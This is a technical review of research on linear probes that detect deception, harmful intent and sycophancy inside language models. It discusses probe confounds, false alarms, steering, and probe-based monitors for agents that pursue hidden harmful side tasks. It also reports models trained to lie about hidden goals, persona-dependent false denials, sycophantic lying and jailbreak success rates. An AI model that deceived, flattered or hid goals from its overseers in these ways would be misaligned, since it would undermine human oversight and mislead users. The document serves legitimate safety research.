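It is hard to tell whether a model has separate directions for different kinds of deception or whether deception interacts with another concept, such as flattery. Suppose lies and honest replies differ along one direction in plain text and along another in flattering text. The interaction contrast of the activations is the difference between those two directions, so the same measurements fit both descriptions. A four-cell test, which compares lies and honest replies in both plain and flattering text, can show whether flattery itself causes the change. Two kinds of deception taken from different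 datasets usually also differ in topic, format and length, any of which could cause the change instead.

### The original deception probe

A false statement doesn't always deceive anyone, and safety researchers care most about models that mislead people in pursuit of a goal. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression probe to detect this kind of deception in Llama-3.3-70B. Each training pair tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then supplies the same true fact as the reply. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the sentence could still end in a lie, but the training data contains no actual lies.

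The probe distinguished deceptive from honest replies that Llama wrote in more realistic scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.964 when the model played a human with a reason to lie, 0.999 when the model reported an illegal insider trade to its manager, and 0.974 when the manager asked a follow-up question about the trade. With a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

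However, honest replies in the same scenarios also scored much higher than ordinary replies, and often exceeded the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe probably responds to whether a scenario is related to deception as well as to whether the reply is deceptive. The AUROC can still be high, because both kinds of reply come from the same scenario. The training data probably causes this, because telling the model to play a dishonest person makes dishonesty a topic of the conversation as well as a plan for the reply.

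A fourth test confounds deception with topic. The researchers told the model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science and right answers to everything else, so almost all the deceptive replies concern dangerous topics and the honest ones don't. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.983, but a probe that detected dangerous topics rather than deception could score just as well.

The threshold was also sensitive to the choice of layer. When the researchers moved the probe two layers later, it caught almost none of the deceptive replies about insider trading at a 1% false-alarm rate, although it still distinguished deceptive from honest replies fairly well.

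### Which kinds of lie transfer?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one kind of truth and tested them on others, also in Llama-3.3-70B. Five of their datasets cover basic kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. One fictional truth is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.

They also built two datasets of less ordinary lies. For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model multiple-choice science questions to get its answers without pressure. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who prefers a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest reply, the user prefers the model's original answer and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart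 by detecting agreement.

In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply is a true or false statement. The researchers label the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | The same kind | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Basic kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
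| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | Basic kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All kinds together | Each kind | About as good as the best single-kind probe |

The AUROC of 0.28 is partly due to the labels. A probe that learned to flag true statements under the dishonest prompt will tend to flag true statements elsewhere, where they are labeled honest. With its sign reversed, the probe would detect plain falsehood with an AUROC of 0.72. A probe that had learned to detect violated expectations should have scored near 1, and a probe for literal truth should have scored near 0. The actual score is between these but closer to that of the literal-truth probe.

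In the other direction, however, probes trained on basic truths scored about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted data. A probe that detected only literal truth would score near zero there, because the labels are reversed, so the dishonest prompt seems to disrupt the signal these probes use. This could be an interaction between truth and the instruction. To check, a researcher would need to run the same statements under an honest prompt and a dishonest one, then test whether probes transfer between the two.

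The multiple-choice format may explain some of the probes' failure on sycophantic lies. The basic datasets mostly contain complete statements, while a sycophantic reply names an answer letter whose truth depends on the question. Testing the probes on multiple-choice lies with no user opinion in the prompt would show how much of the failure comes from the format.

### Shared and separate directions in one model

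Training a probe on every kind of lie at once fixed the poor transfer, so the activations do contain the information needed to detect them. But the model may still not have a common feature for lying. If plain lies shift the activation along u₁ and sycophantic lies shift it along a perpendicular direction u₂, a probe along u₁ + u₂ will detect both.

Ying and colleagues therefore looked for the separate directions. They trained a probe on all the kinds of lie together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first direction was at least 85% accurate on every kind. After also removing directions shared by smaller groups of kinds, they trained new probes on one kind at a time. Most of these still detected their own kind of lie but were close to chance on the others. The same model therefore has both broad and narrow directions, and a probe trained on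 one kind of lie can pick up a mixture of them.

The researchers also found a measure that predicts transfer between probes w_A and w_B almost perfectly:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, and the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. This correlation explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which counts thousands of dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. But w_B is trained on the test domain, so a developer can't use this measure to predict failure on a kind of lie for which there are no labelled examples.

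A base model has only learned to continue text. Training it to be a chat assistant seems to move sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods. Probes trained on four basic kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama's 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The test data for both versions included multiple-choice questions, so the format alone can't easily explain the drop. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so its size depends partly on how they trained the probe.

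A direction that detects many kinds of lie may also be poor for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and measured the gap between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. The sycophancy direction narrowed it even more, which suggests that the general direction did worse because sycophancy was mixed into it.

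### False alarms on jokes and recited lines

A deception probe should also not flag a model that says something false without deceiving anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position* with two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One probe was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and the other on role-play scenarios. Every reply in the new tests was harmless, so any reply that a probe flagged was a false positive.

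| Harmless task | Instructed-pairs probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87–100% false alarms | 87–100% false alarms |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing, translating | Below 36% | Below 36% |

In the recital task, the model plays a student in a rehearsal and repeats an excuse about a grandmother's surgery that the user wrote and knows is fiction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play framing, false content or text related to deception, and cannot distinguish lying from reciting fiction.

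The lower rates in the last row don't necessarily mean the probes handled those tasks better. In one published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the reply isn't false. The published paraphrase and translation examples surround the deceptive line with honest remarks about the task. Because the researchers averaged the probe's score over the whole reply, those remarks could have lowered the average even if the line itself scored high.

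Confounded training data could plausibly explain these false alarms. Both members of each instructed pair involve pretending, so pretending alone can't separate them. But playing a dishonest person is always labelled deceptive, and the data contains no harmless falsehoods from which the probe could learn the difference. The recital, paraphrase and translation tasks reuse deceptive replies from the dataset that supplied the role-play probe's training examples, so a probe that had learned to flag such sentences would flag them in these tasks too.

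These tests can't rule out the other explanations, because they contain only harmless replies. Sarcasm can push an honest reply over the threshold, but the tests don't show whether a deceptive sarcastic reply would score higher still. If it would, sarcasm mainly raises the probe's scores, and a higher threshold for sarcastic text could help; otherwise, sarcasm interferes with the deception signal itself. Finding out would require comparing deceptive and harmless replies in the same sarcastic style. Gupta and colleagues also caution that their results apply to these two probes and may not hold for other training data or models.

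Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead with statements that aren't false. Even a perfect falsehood probe would miss these statements. Retraining it on more varied falsehoods wouldn't help, because it would still detect falsehood rather than deception.

### Lies with and without instructions

Researchers often collect deceptive replies by telling a model to deceive, because models rarely lie unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) examined how this affects a probe. In half of the study, prompts told Llama-3.1-70B to be honest or deceptive. In the other half, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and another language model judged whether the reply was honest.

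| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89% | 0.918 |

The last row shows Luikham's best result for that kind of transfer. The gap was larger on a harder task, in which probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Those trained on spontaneous examples recognised 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

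The instructed data is confounded by design, because the instruction determines the label. A probe can score 100% by detecting the instruction to deceive, but spontaneous deception has no such instruction. In the spontaneous data, both honest and deceptive replies follow prompts that contain an incentive, so a probe can't reliably predict the label by detecting the incentive alone. Luikham similarly suggests that using a judge to label the spontaneous data may have made the probe rely less on features specific to one setting.

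The geometry is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Averaged over the tokens of the reply, the spontaneous and instructed directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where chance would give about 0.01. A cosine of 0.52 could come from two kinds of deception with partly separate directions, or from a single deception direction if the instructed vector also contained a perpendicular instruction component 1.65 times as long as its deception component. When Luikham removed the direction that distinguishes the spontaneous and instructed settings, the cosine rose, so the setting explains at least part of the difference.

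Steering reversed the asymmetry. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random directions. The sample was small because the model rarely fabricated without an instruction. The steering vectors worked even though Luikham took them from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously (53% balanced accuracy).

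### Crossing honesty with a second factor

The failures above come from probes with narrow training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes to detect when a model says something it believes is false. The probes aren't meant to detect intent to deceive or statements that are misleading but true.

About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, but the label depends only on the final reply.

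| First answer | Final reply "Yes" | Final reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | Honest |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "No" alone predicts the label. The probe has to detect whether the final reply fits what came before. Truth and negation combine in the same way, but here the researchers included every combination in the training data. They also balanced the whole dataset by label and controlled for transcript length and number of messages.

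When they use a probe as a monitor, they again add a follow-up question, score it once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and subtract one score from the other. If a sarcastic or role-playing context raises both scores by the same amount, the subtraction removes the shift. It wouldn't remove an interaction, in which the context changes the two scores by different amounts.

The main test measured how well probes detected the steps AI agents took towards a hidden, harmful side task while they also had an ordinary task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena environments and 0.980 on the BashArena environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that saw only the agents' actions. On SHADE-Arena, simple probes did almost as well as more complex ones for most of the larger models. With Kimi K3, however, an ensemble of linear probes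 reached only 0.89, while the two designs that combine information across layers and tokens reached 0.98.

The probes also worked when a hint pressured the model into changing its answer. The researchers kept multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times, then supplied an "answer key" with a different answer. In Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, their most flexible probe detected almost perfectly whether the model was hiding the key's influence. The models' own yes-or-no probabilities detected this about as well.

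This result looks better than the poor transfer to sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues measured, but the two studies differ in many ways. The models are newer, the pressure comes from an answer key instead of an expert's opinion, and a follow-up question asks directly about the influence. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes kept improving as they added training data. Because they kept the mix of sources constant, this shows the value of more data but not how much the four-way design contributed. None of these tests involves sarcasm or recited lines, so it remains unclear whether the new probes would avoid the older ones' false alarms.

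### The same denial under two personas

The hardest lies to label are those about the model itself. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to lie about hidden beliefs. Detectors that worked well on prompted lies did much worse on these models. The exception was a judge that read the models' written reasoning, but the method used to verify the beliefs favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning.

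Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven models of this kind, each with a hidden goal that it denies, and trained an eighth. They tested whether probes could tell these false denials from true denials of goals that a model didn't have. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. Nobody can tell from the text of a denial whether it is a lie, so these probes must use information from inside the model. The models' own yes-or-no probabilities again did about as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both.

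When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the eighth model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. With free-tier customers, it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal to free-tier customers.

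Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie and the probe is correct not to flag it. The denial could also be a lie that the probe missed because the change of persona interfered with detection. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and deciding between them would require evidence from outside the probe about what the model believes under each persona.

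## Can a harm probe tell a harmful request from a harmless one on the same topic?

A scammer might ask for a better phishing email, and a moderator might ask why a phishing email works. A harm probe should flag only the scammer's request. The concept that co-occurs with harm here is the dangerous topic, which appears in nearly every harmful request but also in many legitimate ones.

The usual training data confound harm with topic. Researchers often take direct harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset and harmless everyday ones from the Alpaca dataset, so the two sets also differ in topic, phrasing and punctuation. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out that AdvBench requests end with a full stop and Alpaca requests usually don't, so a punctuation check separates them almost perfectly.

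Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how heavily harm probes rely on phrasing. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets they were trained on. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless content while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

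### The Entanglement Wall study

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) compared requests that share a topic but differ in the action requested, whereas Wang and colleagues varied the topic and kept the phrasing. Language models drafted pairs of similarly worded requests, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand and kept 450, in four separate sets of 70, 120, 217 and 43. The set of 70, called Twin-70, was the main test.

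The probes came from five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz represented each request by one activation vector, taking the maximum of each entry over the request's tokens. Each probe was the difference between the mean vectors of 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca requests. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the pairs.

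The "source" column below shows the AUROC for separating new AdvBench requests from XSTest prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. The other columns are for Twin-70.

| Model | AUROC, source | AUROC, Twin-70 | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
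| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. AUROC also fell for every model on the other three sets, where the probes blocked 47% to 100% of the harmless requests.

An operator who had tested these probes only on XSTest would have had no warning, because they blocked at most 1.2% of its prompts. Many of those prompts use an alarming word about an innocent subject, such as killing a Python process. The harmless requests in Twin-70 are about the dangerous material itself. (A low rate on XSTest isn't guaranteed either: Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of its safe prompts.)

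### Why the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Even the worst probe gave the harmful request the higher score in 58 of 70 pairs. That comparison holds the topic fixed, whereas a threshold has to work for every topic at once. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 7 |
| Phishing | 6 | 4 |

In both pairs, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one, but any threshold low enough to catch the phishing scam also blocks the legitimate malware analysis. The interaction contrast is zero, so a simple shift in scores is enough to cause errors, as it was with flattery.

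The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the topic matters. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that both members of a pair share, an amount a for harmful requests, and independent noise, and that the shared part and the noise are normally distributed. Then

pair ranking = Φ(a / √(2σ²_noise))

AUROC = Φ(a / √(2(σ²_noise + σ²_shared)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Llama, a pair ranking of 0.829 and an AUROC of 0.701 imply that the shared part accounts for about 69% of the variance within each class. For Qwen 2.5 32B it is about 46%. The shared part includes the topic and anything else the two requests have in common, such as their form.

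Some of the false blocking happens because the threshold is too low for these requests. To see how much error would remain with better thresholds, Schwarz kept the probes fixed, chose new thresholds on some of the pairs, and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" only for probes that meet several criteria fixed in advance, including confidence intervals that show a large loss of AUROC and an error above 20% after this recalibration. Three of the five probes met all the criteria. The evidence for the two Qwen models was mixed, because their recalibrated error could plausibly have been as low as 17%.

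### What the alternative probes traded away

Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations and set their thresholds by the same rule. The last row of the table shows a probe trained on different data, described below.

| Probe | Harmful Twin-70 requests caught | Harmless Twin-70 requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94–100% | 69–99% |
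| Logistic regression | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 20–57% | 1–21% |
| Small neural network | 29–53% | 0–6% |
| Whitened difference of means, broader data | 94–97% | 16–26% |

The three alternatives blocked far fewer legitimate requests but missed a third or more of the harmful ones. They had caught 92% to 97% of new AdvBench requests, so the harmful requests in Twin-70 must score lower on these probes than AdvBench requests. Each row uses a single threshold per model, so the table doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. Logistic regression ranked the requests better, with an AUROC of 0.799 to 0.893, and its error after recalibration was 16% to 30%.

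The probe in the last row was trained on about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories. It averages activations over tokens and corrects for how much they vary within each class, much like the Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) rule. Schwarz tested it on three models, and it ranked every Twin-70 pair correctly. On the other three sets, with the same thresholds, it caught 81% to 91% of harmful requests and blocked 5% to 14% of harmless ones. This is the study's best result without training on the pairs, although Schwarz chose to calibrate this probe after seeing how well it ranked the pairs. The data, the pooling and the fitting method all changed, so it's unclear which helped.

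### Training on matched pairs

Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs for three models and tested them on pairs left out of training. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the recalibrated error fell to between 4% and 11%. Probes trained on Twin-70 also reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs. The activations therefore contain the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and the original probes missed it because of how they were trained.

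However, a classifier that used only words and short phrases reached an AUROC of 0.955 on Twin-70 when trained on matched pairs. Adding activations to text features gave no measurable improvement. A probe trained on these pairs could be detecting phrases typical of legitimate work, which a scammer could copy. No probe based only on the request can verify a user's claim to be a moderator.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues used similar training data for chemical weapons, with harmful requests and legitimate questions on related topics. They argue that data alone won't fix the false alarms, because earlier probes trained on plenty of harmless technical text still had them. They blame how probes combine token scores, which lets a few alarming words decide the result. Their probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, then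 averages the eight highest windows, so a single spike counts for less. Training also penalizes uneven scores on harmless conversations.

This improved detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by 36% over strong earlier probes on biology tests. However, the harmless test conversations weren't paired with the harmful ones, so this was an easier test than Twin-70 of whether a probe can tell harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. He and colleagues acknowledge that performance still drops in professional conversations full of technical terms, where the suspicious words are spread throughout and averaging can't dilute them.

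### Limits of the study

The pairs are synthetic, and no second person labelled them. Schwarz had a language model check them without access to the original labels. Its labels matched the originals for 94% of individual requests, and excluding the pairs with contradictory labels changed AUROC by at most 0.023. But it classified the two requests as having the same form in only 72% of pairs, so some pairs differ in more than the requested action.

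Length could also explain part of the shift in scores. Twin-70 requests have 20 to 38 words, which is longer than a typical XSTest question. Taking the maximum over more tokens can only raise each entry of the pooled activation, and this can move the probe's score whatever the topic. Length wouldn't easily explain the overlap between harmful and harmless requests within Twin-70, because both are in the same length range.

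The study covers single English requests to five fairly small models. Its false-block rates come from requests chosen to be difficult, which would be far less common in ordinary traffic.

### Is harm one concept?

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe in Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 subcategories of harm, such as racial hatred and tax fraud. They used ten harmful prompts per subcategory and harmless prompts from Alpaca. They then stacked the 55 probe vectors into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to count how many dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the vectors' total squared length. A single dimension was enough at all but one layer.

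If the vectors have similar lengths, a typical pair must then have a cosine of about 0.95. But this similarity may reflect how the probes were trained more than the model itself. Every probe had to separate harmful questions from Alpaca instructions, so any difference between those two sources could end up in all 55. When the researchers clustered the vectors, the clusters matched the broader harm categories no better than chance. The weapons and data-theft probes shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words from a separate set of prompts, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

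*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory post by Maruyama and Pace about another open model, used up to 1,000 prompts for each of seven categories. The categories' directions overlapped but remained distinct, and the direction for privacy violations was furthest from the rest.

Shah and colleagues also removed the harm directions from the model's activations. On 100 harmful prompts, the share of safe replies rose only from 89% to 91%, whether they removed all 55 directions or just the dominant one. Removal may have had little effect because other directions also carried information about harm. When they trained new probes after removing each original direction, the probes were still 87% accurate on average, compared with 90% before removal.

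Steering along the dominant direction worked much better. At the best strength, all the replies were safe, and the score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Steering cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, the attack succeeded every time, with or without steering.

### A request that falls under two harm categories

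Suppose a fake job advert is designed to steal applicants' data. If the probes for scams and data theft have a cosine of 0.95 and the effects of the two harms add, each probe would score about 1 for either harm alone and 1.95 for both. A monitor using these probes would easily flag the request but couldn't identify which harm it contained. That would be enough for a general alarm, but an operator who applies different rules to weapons and tax fraud needs to know which harm is present.

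Shah and colleagues came close to testing this with a handwritten prompt that combined five kinds of harm. The probe for employment scams responded strongly to phrases about company databases, client files and collecting sensitive information, which fit data theft at least as well as employment scams. This is only one example, and a proper test would use the four-cell design.

### Harmfulness and refusal

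A harm probe may also detect whether the model is about to refuse, since chat models refuse most openly harmful requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at the model's mistakes. It compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request.

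| Request | Closest group at the end of the request | Closest group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complies | Harmful requests it refuses | Harmless requests it accepts |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Harmless requests it accepts | Harmful requests it refuses |

Activations therefore group by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

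A low cosine between two directions is, by itself, weak evidence that they represent different concepts. Llorente-Saguer built two directions from harmful and harmless prompts. One used the maximum over the request's tokens, and the other used the last token of the prompt, as is standard for a refusal direction. The directions were 73 degrees apart, yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's activations. The choice of token can change the direction a lot even when the labels stay the same.

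Steering gives more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement. But "No" is also a typical way to refuse, and in their example about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". So the answer may not reflect the model's judgement once that direction is added. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make a better test.

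Tests on models with refusal removed also suggest that harm is represented separately from refusal. Llorente-Saguer tested versions of four small models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, and harm probes scored within 0.003 AUROC of their results on the original models. A harm probe could therefore remain useful when a jailbreak, or steering for an unrelated purpose, weakens refusal. It won't catch every jailbreak, because *HARC* (2026) finds that some attacks suppress the harmfulness direction instead.

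These results don't show whether the "harmfulness" direction represents harm or a dangerous topic. Adding it to a request for a cake recipe could make the model treat the topic as dangerous, which would also change the answer to "Certainly". Measuring the direction on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic would help distinguish the two explanations.

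## Can sycophancy be separated from honest agreement and praise?

Studying sycophancy comes closest to directly testing whether tools for one safety concept work while another is present. A single reply can both endorse a false claim and flatter the user, and a researcher can add or remove either behavior separately, which is the basis of the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues.

### Varying the claim and the praise independently

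The study distinguishes three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement means repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise means flattering the user, regardless of the answer. In the running example, the reply that flatters the user and accepts that 18 − 12 is 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

The questions cover simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements. A correct answer counted as known only if it was at least 2.7 times as probable as any other under a neutral prompt and appeared in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. Some replies contain remarks that only resemble praise, such as "You are not exceptional", so detecting a comment about the user isn't enough to identify praise. The prompts introduce the user as a maths professor, so calling the user brilliant for a simple subtraction is always excessive.

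*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a dataset with tighter control over wording. Both examples in a pair have the same assistant reply, such as "Yes, that's right," and differ only in whether the user's claim is true. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting a false claim in the user's message. Vennemeyer and colleagues also include replies that disagree with the user, which makes that shortcut less useful.

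### How the directions diverge across layers

For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues took the activation at the end of each reply and computed the difference of means between replies that show the behaviour and all other replies. They did this in nine datasets, extracted the main direction the datasets share for each behaviour, and compared the behaviours' directions layer by layer.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They start to diverge around layer 10, reach a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and partly realign after layer 30. The praise direction has a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, show the same pattern.

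The directions' classification errors changed across layers along with their geometry. In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the directions separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but misclassified 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine and 51% of genuine agreements as sycophantic. In late layers, these error rates fell to 7% and 6%.

### Two kinds of agreement, or agreement plus truth?

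A cosine near zero might suggest that the model has two separate kinds of agreement, but a simpler arrangement gives the same number. Suppose agreeing with the user shifts the activation by a, and giving a true answer shifts it by a perpendicular vector t. Sycophantic agreement is then an agreeing reply that is false, and genuine agreement is an agreeing reply that is true. If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, comparing each behaviour with all other replies gives

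w_syc = ⅔(a − t)  and  w_gen = ⅔(a + t)

and the cosine between the two is

(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

A cosine of 0.99 means t is 7% as long as a. The cosine drops to 0.07 when t is 93% as long as a, even though both behaviours still share the same agreement direction. The divergence by layer 25 could therefore show where the model has computed whether the answer is right.

The component t may not be the ordinary truth direction, because truth probes trained on plain statements barely detected the sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues tested. A researcher could check this by comparing t with a truth direction built from text in which no user makes a claim.

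### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each vector during generation and measured all three behaviours. The table gives average changes over all layers, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of layers where the target changed by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour. (Off-target changes below one point count as one.)

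| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in target | Largest off-target change | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
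| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

Steering always changed the target behaviour much more than the others, but the starting rates limit what we can conclude from some of these figures. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim and nearly always agreed with a true one. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement and praise upwards and genuine agreement downwards. Steering against genuine agreement couldn't have reduced sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero. For the same reason, we can't tell from these questions whether a developer could remove sycophancy without losing honest agreement.

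A steering vector can increase sycophantic agreement while barely affecting genuine agreement, even if the model has no separate mechanism for sycophantic agreement. If the model has a single agreement direction, a, and a truth direction, t, adding a − t makes it more agreeable and less truthful. When the user's claim is false, both changes make the model more likely to repeat it. When the claim is true, they work against each other, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

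The evidence on praise is less direct. The researchers measured praise by having the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective and scoring the result with a classifier. They measured agreement on different prompts, so the two rates don't show how often one reply contained both agreement and praise. They also steered only one behaviour at a time, so the study can't show whether the effects would add.

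This measure also covers only praise of the person. The follow-up *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise is for what the user has produced, such as an argument or a decision. Praising someone's argument is close to agreeing with it, so this kind of praise may be harder to separate from agreement than praise like "You are brilliant".

### Harder questions and longer conversations

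The effects were much smaller on 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't filter these prompts by whether the model knew the answer. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of replies and with a true claim in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement at one layer, with eight times the earlier strength, lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 percentage points and agreement with true claims by 0.2.

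The paper reports this as a selectivity of 4.5, but that figure is just the change in the target in points, because the calculation counts the off-target change of 0.2 points as 1 point. Relative to their starting rates, sycophantic agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%. Steering towards genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points and raised sycophantic agreement by 0.9 points.

In multi-turn conversations from another benchmark, SYCON-Bench, the sycophancy vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. The two vectors had more similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more changes per conversation), and neither affected praise.

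### Removing one behaviour's directions

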